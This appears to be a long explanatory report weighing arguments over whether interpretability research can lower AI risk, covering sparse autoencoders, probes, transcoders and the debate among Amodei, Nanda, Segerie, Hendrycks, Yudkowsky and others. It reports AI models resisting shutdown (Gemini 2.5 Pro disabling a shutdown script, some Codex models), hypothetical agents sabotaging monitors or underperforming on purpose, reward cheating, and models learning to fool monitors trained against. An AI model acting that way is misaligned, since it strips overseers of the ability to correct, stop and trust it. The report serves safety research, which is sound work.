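Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from a layer with 512 neurons. The smallest autoencoder had 512 features and the largest had 131,072. Larger autoencoders tend to split broad features into finer ones. For example, a "bank" feature might become one feature for investment banks and another for river banks. The number of features a model has therefore depends partly on how finely researchers choose to divide its activations.

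If Amodei is right that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most about 3 per cent of the total. Which features are found also depends partly on chance. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, although frequent and clear features are more stable.

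Some features also fail to activate on inputs they should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A monitor that relied on a "deception" feature could miss some kinds of deception for the same reason.

### Labelling features and tracing circuits

A person who spent one minute on each feature would need about 250 working years to label 30 million features, and more than 8,000 to label a billion. AI models therefore do most of the labelling. Researchers can check a label by having a model use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

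In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) accepts that this sort of automation may be necessary, but would prefer people to do the analysis if they can. If one AI system audits another, people need some reason to trust the auditor. Olah worries that many solutions to this problem would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods, which would remove much of its value.

The next task is to find out how features combine. In image models, researchers could read some circuits directly from the weights. In one model, a wheel detector fed into a car detector through connections that were positive only at the bottom of the image, because that is where a car's wheels are.

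Language models need more preparation because an autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how a layer turns its input into its output. Researchers therefore train a related tool called a transcoder to imitate the layer's calculation using sparse features. In the version used for the Dallas example, a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of several later layers. The researchers replace the original layers with these transcoders, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. In the simplest case, that contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection. They keep the strongest paths to the answer, group similar features, and test the resulting diagram by changing those features in the real model.

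Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, of which people have traced only a few by hand. Barez and colleagues write that most current methods explain how a model chose a single token, and that behaviour unfolding over many tokens is much harder to analyse. This seriously limits the methods' use for detecting, for example, an agent that spends four days on a deliberately useless experiment.

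### Scan, treat and scan again

Amodei wants to turn these tools into an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing many kinds of fault, including tendencies to lie or seek power. A developer would scan the model, try to correct any faults with ordinary training methods, and scan it again to check whether the correction had worked. In the case of the agent that sabotaged the monitor, the first scan might show that features related to concealment were active whenever the agent wrote scoring code. After retraining, the second scan would have to show that those features were no longer active during that task and that no others had taken over their role.

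The second scan is informative only if the retraining has not taught the model to pass it. Amodei therefore compares the scan to a test set, the examples researchers hold back from training to get a fair measure of performance. He advises against training production models directly on features or circuits. He also warns against consulting the scan too often during one training run, because each result developers act on leaks a little information about the test into the training. He does not say how many scans would be too many.

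Amodei bet that a reliable scan would be ready within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic set an earlier goal, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is about a year away. That goal is also less demanding, since a test could detect most problems and still miss the ones that a very advanced model had hidden. Because such models might arrive before the scan was ready, Amodei described interpretability as in a race with AI progress. He wanted more researchers to join the field. He also wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to make the scan work.

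Olah has been more cautious. In the 2021 interview he said that scale worried him most, that by optimism he meant perhaps a more than 50 per cent chance, and that he was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic". In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reports Olah's guess that a model's concepts become clearer as it approaches human ability, then increasingly alien beyond that level. If that is right, the tools may work well up to roughly human-level AI but not far past it.

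### Olah's routes to safety, and the terms they would change

Hubinger lists, in order of importance, four ways Olah thought transparency could make AI safer, and separately discusses a fifth, which is to change the field of machine learning.

The most important use is auditing, in which developers inspect a model before release and start again if it has learned the wrong thing. Auditing raises the "extra detection" term in the risk formula. To measure progress, Olah's team at OpenAI used an auditing game in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to diagnose the change from its internals. Teams have since played such games with language models, sometimes successfully. In 2019, the argument for auditing assumed that the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools, but Amodei's argument depends on auditing working when the model is trying to deceive them.

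Under deliberate design, developers would build models from an understanding of why they work, instead of trying many methods and keeping whatever scores best. This would lower the risk before any testing, because fewer models would have faults. In Carlsmith's chain, it would reduce the 40 per cent probability assigned to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. It could also speed up AI progress in general. Olah accepted this, but bet that the gain in safety would outweigh it.

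On the same premise, developers could also give feedback on how a model reaches its answers, much as a teacher marks a student's working, to train it to do the right thing for the right reasons. But this conflicts with Amodei's advice to keep the scan out of training. Olah and his co-authors had themselves warned that a model might learn to fool them by looking right in their interface. The two uses are hard to combine unless developers keep some tools for training and others for testing.

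The fourth route is "microscope AI". People would train a model to predict data, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, so they would have less need for AI agents. That would weaken the incentive to build dangerous systems, which is the subject of Carlsmith's second premise. Olah thinks microscope AI is unlikely to compete with agents, so this route probably does little to lower the risk.

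Finally, Olah hoped to persuade machine learning researchers to care more about understanding and less about benchmark scores. He compared the field to people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood, and who might not see the danger in a bigger bridge until someone showed them a proper structural analysis. A field with higher standards would be more likely to hold back a model that nobody understood, which raises the chance of an effective response. Amodei doubts that companies would slow down for safety, but thinks it "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and he considers interpretability the most likely source of such evidence.

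Most of the expected benefit comes from detection. In the earlier optimistic case, internal evidence revealed half of the hidden faults and reduced the risk by 28 per cent. If a mature scan caught 90 per cent of them and nothing else changed, the research would cut the risk by about half, from 10 per cent to 5. In that example, companies fail to respond to the faults they find a fifth of the time. With the mature scan, those failures would lose more of the possible benefit than undetected faults would.

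### From features to behaviour

Researchers can find a feature in a model without knowing what the model will do. A model may have a "deception" feature because its training data included a lot of crime fiction, and the feature may be active when the model warns somebody about a scam. Amodei himself raises the problem, imagining that researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model and then asking, "So what?" Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may identify one pathway and miss others that produce the same behaviour, and that a change that works on one task may fail on another.

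Olah replies that features and circuits are a foundation for claims about behaviour. Mathematicians seldom work directly from axioms, but they can use them to check a doubtful proof. He thinks researchers could similarly break a claim about a model's behaviour into smaller claims about circuits and check each one. This would guard against a common mistake, in which a probe finds a "dog head" signal in an image model one layer too early because that layer already detects snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head. Tracing the circuit would show that the model had not yet combined them.

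The ultimate aim is to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Testing cannot establish this, because there will always be inputs that nobody has tried. If researchers had a complete set of features, they might be able to check all of them. But behaviour depends on combinations of features, and a billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Olah therefore hopes that features come in families that people can study together. They do in image models, where one kind of regularity made some early circuits as much as 50 times simpler. He also gives a hypothetical example in which researchers find that social reasoning occupies only 0.1 per cent of a model, so auditors know where to look for attempts to mislead them.

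The reply explains how features could lead to predictions, but there is little evidence that they will do so in large models. The strongest early success was in an image model, where researchers understood a set of curve-detecting circuits with about 50,000 parameters well enough to write working weights for it by hand. In 2021, when the largest language models already had hundreds of billions of parameters, Olah wrote that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. He later called the idea of checking a complete set of features "vague" and "highly speculative". The evidence would be stronger if researchers examined only a model's internals and correctly predicted its behavior in untested situations.

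## The view that partial understanding is one useful layer of protection

Neel Nanda once shared the hope of understanding models almost completely. He worked under Olah at Anthropic, and he figured out the Fourier method that the small network had learned for modular addition. He now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and he told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well". He has gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it will be a medium one.

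### Why Nanda does not expect high reliability

In May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, Nanda argued that no current line of research would produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He meant safeguards with roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he did not insist on the exact figure. He had once believed that interpretability could be that reliable, because it would be hard for a deceptive model to fake its own computations. He came to think that he had been holding behavioural tests to a standard of rigour that tests of a model's internals could not meet either.

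Interpretability tools make mistakes. Sparse autoencoders leave some of the activations unexplained, and researchers can misread the features they do find. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the results against, so researchers rely on indirect measures of varying quality. AI systems do much of the labelling and add their own errors. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot interpret them.

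Even good tools would have trouble showing that something is absent. Finding a deceptive circuit would be strong evidence against a model, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model is safe, because researchers may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model before they could rule one out. If a model has a billion features, as Amodei suspects, understanding 99.99 per cent of them would still leave 100,000 unexplained.

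How worrying that is depends on what the remainder contains. Nanda thinks models have some clean structure and a long, messy tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part. If so, researchers could ignore much of the tail, but he admits he can't be sure. Alternatively, researchers could build a new model from only the 99.9 per cent that people understood. Nanda allows that this might work under a strict enough definition of understanding, but he doubts that it is practical. He also worries that many parts which make sense individually could combine into something nobody foresaw.

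Some researchers think the first of these difficulties is smaller than it looks. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In his main example, the last layer of an old image model had almost no readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Nanda disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). If Cammarata is right, researchers could study models directly and with fewer errors, but they would still have to show that no combination of readable neurons amounts to deception.

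Nanda was not very confident in his forecast. He thought the outlook could change if a new way of training models emerged, or if large numbers of AI systems did interpretability research, a possibility he felt unable to reason about well.

### A signal with different errors

Nanda still thinks the research is useful. "Mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful," he told the podcast's host, Robert Wiblin. He wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards, so that a fault has to get past all of them. A test of a model's internals can be worth adding even if other tests are more accurate, provided it misses different faults from the others. The value of the second test in the earlier example depended on the same condition.

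There is some reason to expect probes and behavioral tests to miss different problems, because a probe that has learned the wrong pattern will fail whether or not the model has noticed that it is being tested. Only experiments can show how much the misses differ.

Probes also cost little to run, because they reuse numbers that the model has already computed. Suppose a developer uses a second model to check an AI agent's actions, and this model costs as much to run as the agent. Checking every action doubles the bill, while checking only the 2 per cent that a probe flags adds about 2 per cent. However, the second model then never checks the actions that the probe misses.

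Nanda sees two further uses for internal methods. They can fix flaws in behavioural tests, as when Anthropic used steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. They can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour. Researchers can then check these explanations by other means, so a wrong one wastes only some time.

In 2025 Nanda still ranked reading a model's written reasoning above interpretability as a way to catch misbehaviour in early powerful systems. That ranking depends on models continuing to write their reasoning down. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This behavioural method has therefore become less dependable. Partly because of this change, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from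 its long-term aim of full understanding and towards work that could help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. This brings the company most associated with the ambitious programme closer to Nanda's priorities.

### What the work on sparse autoencoders taught

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to make any activation readable. They judged their progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations while keeping few features active. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025, calls this a significant tactical error. The scores improved, but a perfect reconstruction was never likely, and the team could not say how accurate a reconstruction had to be before the features became useful for anything.

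Later work supports the suspicion that they had been relying on the wrong measure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data they had made with known features. Three of the four captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues learned more when they used the autoencoders to try to detect whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, for something harmful. Some requests used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training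 data.

They compared a plain probe, which can draw on all the activations, with sparse probes that could use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the sparse probes to cope better with new jailbreaks, because a handful of meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns. The result went the other way:

- The plain probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance.
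- The best single feature could not fit even the training examples.
- Around 20 features together fitted the training examples, but did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new prompts.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders had also discarded relevant information. When a plain probe read their reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

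This result comes from one task and has more than one possible explanation. "Harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no single feature for it. The autoencoders were also useful in preparing the plain probe's training data. The researchers learned from one feature that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they removed this clue before training the probe. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar help from simpler methods, and they found that sparse probes rarely performed best across many datasets. Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that autoencoders were a poor tool for detecting a known concept.

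The plain probe's near-perfect score also calls for caution, because it came from detecting harmful requests from users rather than harmful aims in the model. Nanda also points out that nobody had yet had much chance to try to defeat the probe.

Google DeepMind cut back its autoencoder research as a result. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said autoencoders were still good at suggesting ideas when researchers did not know what they were looking for. An autoencoder might help a researcher who has no idea why an agent's experiments keep failing. If the researcher already suspects the agent of deliberately underperforming, collecting examples and training a probe would work better.

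### A goal, a scored task and the simplest method

The team drew a general procedure from this experience. Researchers first choose a goal that matters for the safety of future systems, which the team calls a North Star. They then find a proxy task that tracks this goal and that they can score on today's models. The team judges a task by whether success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

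| Goal | Task to score today | How the two could come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Find hidden aims in powerful systems | Plant an aim in a model and ask people who do not know it to find it | They may find it by searching the training data for odd documents |
| Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that current models tell, such as false claims about tests they ran | The detector may catch open admissions and miss strategic lies |
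| Stop models behaving differently under test | Suppress test awareness in a current model | The steering may itself cause the bad behaviour that follows |

Researchers should then try the simplest method that might work, such as asking the model, reading its reasoning or training a probe, and build something more elaborate only if that fails. Exploration is useful, but the team tries to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm the findings.

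They followed their own advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. While working through maths problems, the model learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems came first. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they ended the investigation without using any internal evidence. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

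An obvious objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Researchers who spend a year raising a score may only be exploiting quirks of the task. The team accepts this danger and responds by repeatedly asking how the task and the goal could diverge, testing on different data, and changing the task when it no longer tracks the goal. Lindsey's group at Anthropic, whose work the team admires, goes further and uses scored tasks mainly as a check at the end.

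These habits will catch the kinds of drift that somebody thinks to look for. Nobody can directly measure the gap between a task and the goal, because the goal concerns models that do not exist yet, so a task may stop tracking the goal without anyone noticing. Still, the reconstruction scores of 2024 had the same weakness and no stated goal to compare them with, so the procedure improves on what the team did before.

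A related worry is that research judged only by a score will stop producing understanding. The team replies that a task can test understanding. For example, researchers claimed that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it did. The ambitious view depends on this kind of prediction from internals to behaviour, though refusal is a much simpler behaviour than deception.

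### Ngo and Shah on marginal work

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that planning backwards from impact steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety had become "marginalist", with people pursuing small improvements and no longer even trying to solve alignment. He saw the team's new approach as a step in that direction, though a more principled one than most.

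Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that many people believe such work can reduce the risk substantially. He wrote that most progress in the world comes about this way. He listed several methods that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring written reasoning and interpreting models that reason at length, even if nobody could be certain beforehand that they would.

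Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because it had combined two complaints. One was about work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. The other was about engineering, which tries to make models safer without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence. He thought ambitious interpretability had aimed at science, whereas pragmatic interpretability aimed at engineering and might turn into persuasion. He thought engineering could reduce the risk, but only with luck, and that it could easily do harm. Shah agreed that any particular effort might backfire but expected the total effect to be clearly positive.

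Shah's best argument is that the effect of an improvement depends on how likely success already is. He assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. On a standard logistic curve, an improvement that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50 to 60 per cent would raise it from 5 per cent to only about 7. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent, so Shah found it odd that Ngo thought ordinary improvements would achieve so little.

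The argument is persuasive if the improvements are real, but it does not establish whether they are. The earlier risk formula shows how the harm Ngo fears could happen. If a company trusts its tools and therefore deploys more widely, the wider deployment can cancel the tools' benefit. The team concedes that some of the field should pursue open-ended science, though its members disagree about how much. They still think the next researcher to join the field would usually do more good on a scored task.

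### Which terms this view expects to move

In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team puts most weight on one expected benefit, explaining suspicious acts. If a model inserts a security hole into monitoring code, its developer needs to know whether it was scheming or confused, with evidence good enough to justify a costly response. The team's aim is "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", because explaining one act is much easier than proving that a model will never deceive anyone. In the risk formula, such explanations raise the chance of an effective response. They also help with faults that people have already noticed in a model's behaviour but might otherwise dismiss as bugs, a case the formula leaves out.

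Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested would help behavioural tests catch more faults. Monitors that need little compute would catch more after release, perhaps including deliberate underperformance. The team also hopes to prevent some faults by using a model's internals to influence what it learns. However, the team warns that enough training pressure breaks every such method and that better training data is often a simpler remedy.

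Nanda has not put a number on "medium". As an invented example, suppose half of a 10 per cent risk comes from hidden faults, internal evidence reveals 30 per cent of these, and companies respond well 60 per cent of the time. That removes 9 per cent of the risk. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the risk comes from faults that people see but misread, and that better explanations help them fix a fifth of these. That removes a further 6 per cent, so the total risk falls from 10 per cent to 8.5 per cent.

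If superintelligent systems accounted for half of the risk and the tools did nothing against them, the risk would fall only to 9.25 per cent. Nanda thinks the work would still be worth doing, because earlier systems could be dangerous too. Developers might also use those earlier systems to help make the next generation safe, if they could be fairly sure that the systems were not sabotaging them, though he is unsure how much that would help.

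## The views that this research will lower the risk little

Nanda expects a medium-sized benefit from interpretability, but other people in AI safety expect a small one. Some think that behavioural testing, regulation or other work would lower the risk more for the same effort. Others think that even if developers could detect problems very well, they would still have no way to build a system with the right goals. A much better probe would weaken the case for preferring behavioural tests, but it would hardly weaken the argument that nobody could fix the problems it found.

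### Segerie's case for using other methods

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie used to steer students towards interpretability but came to think he had sent too many into the field. In a 2023 essay, he went through Nanda's list of twenty ways the research might reduce the risk and concluded that, for almost any purpose, "it is probably better to do it without" interpretability.

One item on the list was predicting what future systems will do. Segerie pointed out that ordinary tests had revealed new abilities before research into internals did, which is the wrong order for prediction. Researchers noticed from such tests that a model can suddenly learn to copy a random sequence during training, and only afterwards found the circuit responsible. People could also tell, without looking inside either model, that the image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell and that its rival Imagen could two months later.

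Segerie's more serious objection concerned deception. A deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when somebody examines it. Segerie quoted Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. A model might behave well under supervision because that is generally a good way to gain influence, and form no plan to betray anyone until it had the chance. A scan before then would find no plot. Hubinger had also sorted interpretability into eight levels of difficulty, of which only the top two would help much against deception, and Segerie put the field at level two.

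He preferred to provoke bad behaviour with adversarial prompts, to study small models built to deceive, and to read models' written reasoning. He thought it about 60 per cent likely that the first dangerous systems would do their important reasoning in more or less readable English. Above all, he wanted more work on governance. He argued that people could avoid catastrophe with enough coordination, whatever the state of the science, but that no amount of interpretability would be enough by itself.

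In the risk formula, Segerie's argument keeps the share of risk from hidden faults small by assuming that better behavioural methods would leave little for internal tests to find. Evidence since 2023 for that assumption is mixed. The first widely noticed demonstrations of models deceiving people came from prompting and behavioural analysis. But models' written reasoning has become a less dependable guide, as Lindsey's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows, and internal evidence has added information in some cases. In 2025 OpenAI researchers compared an ordinary version of GPT-4o with one that had learned to cheat its reward. Both scored 0 per cent on the main test for misalignment, but a feature associated with toxic characters was more active in the one that cheated.

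Segerie reviewed his own essay a little over a year after writing it. Sparse autoencoders had surprised him, because friends of his had tried the idea earlier without success. He conceded that he had been too confident and that listing a model's features might be a route to safety after all. He still saw large gaps, since the autoencoders he discussed reproduced only about 65 per cent of the variation in the activations and nobody had applied them to the largest models. He also argued that they should fail a test in which a model is trained to misbehave only when it sees a certain trigger, and an autoencoder is then trained on text without the trigger. No feature for the deception would appear, though he allowed that the test might be a little unfair to the autoencoder, since the data that teaches a model such behaviour does contain deception. He barely changed his mind about his main claim.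 He could not name one technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, though he was impressed by simple probes that had caught models with planted triggers.

In replies to the original essay, Hubinger complained that Segerie had left out half of his view, which was that detecting deception without interpretability is even harder, and Shah described his team's work as a bet on new tools that later alignment methods could use. Ngo objected that nobody can list the uses of a breakthrough in advance, much as he later did to Google DeepMind. Segerie answered that this would justify any research at all, which seems right. But Ngo also noticed that Segerie had mostly asserted the merits of the alternatives, which an argument about opportunity cost has to show, and Segerie agreed that he had not yet made the positive case for governance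 work.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to comparing interpretability with methods that don't look inside the model. Looking inside takes extra work, and interpretability then has to outperform the methods that skip it. The research that survives is whatever performed best, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a fair warning about judging a young field too early, but a company deciding how to spend this year's safety budget still has to make the comparison.

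### Whether anyone can explain a complex system from its parts

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has doubted mechanistic interpretability for longer than most, and left it out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the field works at the wrong level. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. The paper describes a large model as the same kind of system, with a huge number of weakly connected parts that together produce behaviour none of them shows alone.

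Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that an advanced model is too big to be explained in terms a person could hold in mind. Its weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a model could be compressed by a factor of a billion, they reason, nobody would have needed such a big one. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018, saying that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which are where a system is most likely to do something dangerous.

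Skeptics also cite disappointing results from this research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, hardly changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the model had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind spent months finding the components that its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model used for a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of what the model did.

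The size argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone could understand a whole model, but it does not show that every useful question about a model needs a long answer. For example, one sentence can explain the single direction behind a model's refusals. The comparison with weather is also a weaker objection than it looks, because forecasters do calculate from physical laws, which they apply to parcels of air rather than molecules. The search for features is roughly a search for the equivalent of those parcels.

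Hendrycks does not reject internal evidence either. He favours representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that go with a trait such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress them. This report calls those methods probing and steering. His argument therefore implies that studying circuits adds almost nothing to detection, but leaves open how much probes could add. Among the field's failures he counts the defeat of sparse autoencoders by a "simple baseline" at spotting harmful requests, and that baseline was itself a probe reading the model's activations. In practice he is now fairly close to Nanda, and when Google DeepMind announced its change of direction, he thanked Nanda for doing it publicly.

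They still part company over how much to spend on the ambitious programme. Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut it back and plan on the assumption that it will fail. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers a reply to people who would sooner push ahead and leave the theory until later: if that were your position, you should at least hope that somebody else was doing the opposite. That justifies a few teams. It is a weaker defence of the share of newcomers the subject was attracting in 2023, when 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course for safety researchers, were on interpretability. (One of the organisers replied that the projects were there to teach engineering.)

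### False confidence and help to capability research

The research could also do harm, for example by persuading people that they understand AI systems better than they do.

In 2023, for example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI systems being black boxes, and it later told the British parliament the same. Interpretability researchers, including Nanda, immediately said the claim was false, and one of the firm's partners eventually admitted this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recount the episode in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As far as they know, nobody corrected the record with either government.

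Segerie recalled spending five hours on a paper about small transformers and coming away with a feeling of understanding that he now distrusts. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the field's risks. Segerie also suspected that some safety research serves mainly to make the big laboratories' other work look respectable.

In the earlier example of two tests, a developer might think the internal test catches half of the remaining faults when it catches only a tenth. The developer would then estimate that 2.4 per cent of models are faulty, when the true share is 4.2 per cent. This error does harm if it leads the developer to give its models more freedom.

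Behavioural tests also produce false confidence, so the company would not necessarily be better off without the test. The remedy in both cases is to measure how much a test misses before relying on it. If nobody has done that, the critics are right that a new tool can leave people less safe.

The other possible harm is that understanding models helps companies build stronger ones. Segerie thought in 2023 that this was already happening. Work on induction heads, the circuits that continue a repeated pattern, had contributed to new architectures. A method for making models run faster closely resembled the logit lens, a tool for reading a model's provisional answer from its middle layers. He expected such uses to outpace safety uses because capability is easier to measure than safety.

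In the MTAIR project's race, research that improves capabilities would make dangerous systems arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. The same research can be useful for capabilities and useless for safety, because a trick that speeds up a model is worth using if it works most of the time, whereas a test for deception has to work on the models that act to evade it.

By the time of his review, Segerie thought he had probably been wrong about interpretability boosting AI capabilities, since it had not noticeably done so and seemed better at deleting abilities than adding them. The field's small size also suggests that it adds little to capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 there was about one interpretability researcher for every thousand people working to make AI more capable. At that ratio, each interpretability researcher would have to advance capabilities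 ten times as much as each of those people to add even 1 per cent to the pace.

That could change if the ambitious programme succeeded. Hendrycks and Hiscott's size argument implies this, because anyone who could summarise a model that well could probably rebuild it to run with far less computing power. Segerie, too, would not be very surprised if interpretability one day led to a new way of building AI. The concern therefore applies much more to Olah's hope of full understanding than to a probe used to detect sabotage.

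### Yudkowsky and Soares on what an alarm is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the alignment problem since long before language models. They think interpretability is only between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be. They still support the research. About a decade ago they told a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way, and they would give the same advice today.

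Yudkowsky's reaction to a demonstration by the research group Transluce shows both attitudes. Language models at the time tended to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers asked a small Llama model which was bigger and looked at its strongest activations. Some were related to the September 11 attacks and others to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky strongly applauded the work, but also noted that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. The engineers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could have said exactly what every number in it meant.

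Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument would hold even if the tools were mature. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* they imagine that researchers get lucky and build an alarm that catches some fraction of a system's deceptive thoughts. When the alarm goes off, the developers can stop, or they can retrain the system until the alarm is quiet, which may only hide the thoughts. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is far easier to train an AI to fool the monitor, or even itself, than to train it to want a future that is good for people.

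They think the unwanted thought would keep coming back because it is correct. A system whose preferences differ from its operators' would get more of what it wants by getting round them. The general skill that lets it notice opportunities in science or business would let it notice this one too. Developers can punish each form the thought takes, but the system could still rediscover it. To remove the cause, developers would have to change what the system wants, and an alarm that detects the thought doesn't show them how to do that.

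In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that learning that a moderately strong system is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a very strong one that isn't. He also argued that optimising a system against the thoughts people can read in it also makes its thoughts harder to read.

If this argument is right, the chance of an effective response is close to zero, and better detection would hardly lower the risk. Suppose a mature scan catches 90 per cent of hidden faults, and those faults make up 70 per cent of the risk. The scan would then remove about 3 per cent of the risk if the chance of an effective response were 5 per cent, and more than 31 per cent if it were 50 per cent.

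However, withholding the model also counts as an effective response, so the figure can be near zero only if developers cannot repair the fault and will not stop. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second claim in *Will there be warning shots?*, where they note that AI systems have already tried blackmail and escape in laboratory settings and that humanity responded with "a collective shrug". In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* they use the example of OceanGate, which took paying passengers down to the *Titanic* in a submersible, to illustrate that having a warning is different from having something to do about it. Yet they recommend that humanity back away from building superintelligence. Interpretability would help with that if evidence from inside a model could persuade anyone to back away, which Amodei thinks is just barely possible.

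The argument about repair is strongest where developers train directly against the detector, which Google DeepMind's team also accepts is a danger. It is weaker if developers keep the detector out of training and use it to compare ways of making a model. They could train ten versions, see which developed the bad aim, and learn something about what causes it without a theory of good aims. Some faults will also turn out to be shallow, as Gemini's resistance to shutdown did.

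Yudkowsky would answer that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and that people get only one attempt at the first system able to overpower them. He thinks ordinary science would solve the problem if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he notes that for decades everyone built neural networks with a clumsy component called the sigmoid, because nobody had yet discovered that a simpler one works better. He expects the first critical attempt at alignment to rely on similarly immature methods. His critics reply that he gives too little weight to the many attempts before the critical one, when failure is survivable. Much of the disagreement about interpretability is over whether these early failures resemble later ones. If they do, a detector that exposes them is valuable even before anyone knows a general fix.

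### The Alignment Research Center's mathematical route

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, and recently returned to run it, agrees with part of this view. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case, he writes, developers who detect misalignment "may not have great responses available". They could put more effort into methods that had stopped working, or try to slow down, which he expects to get harder with every month of delay. He wants a different method ready before that happens.

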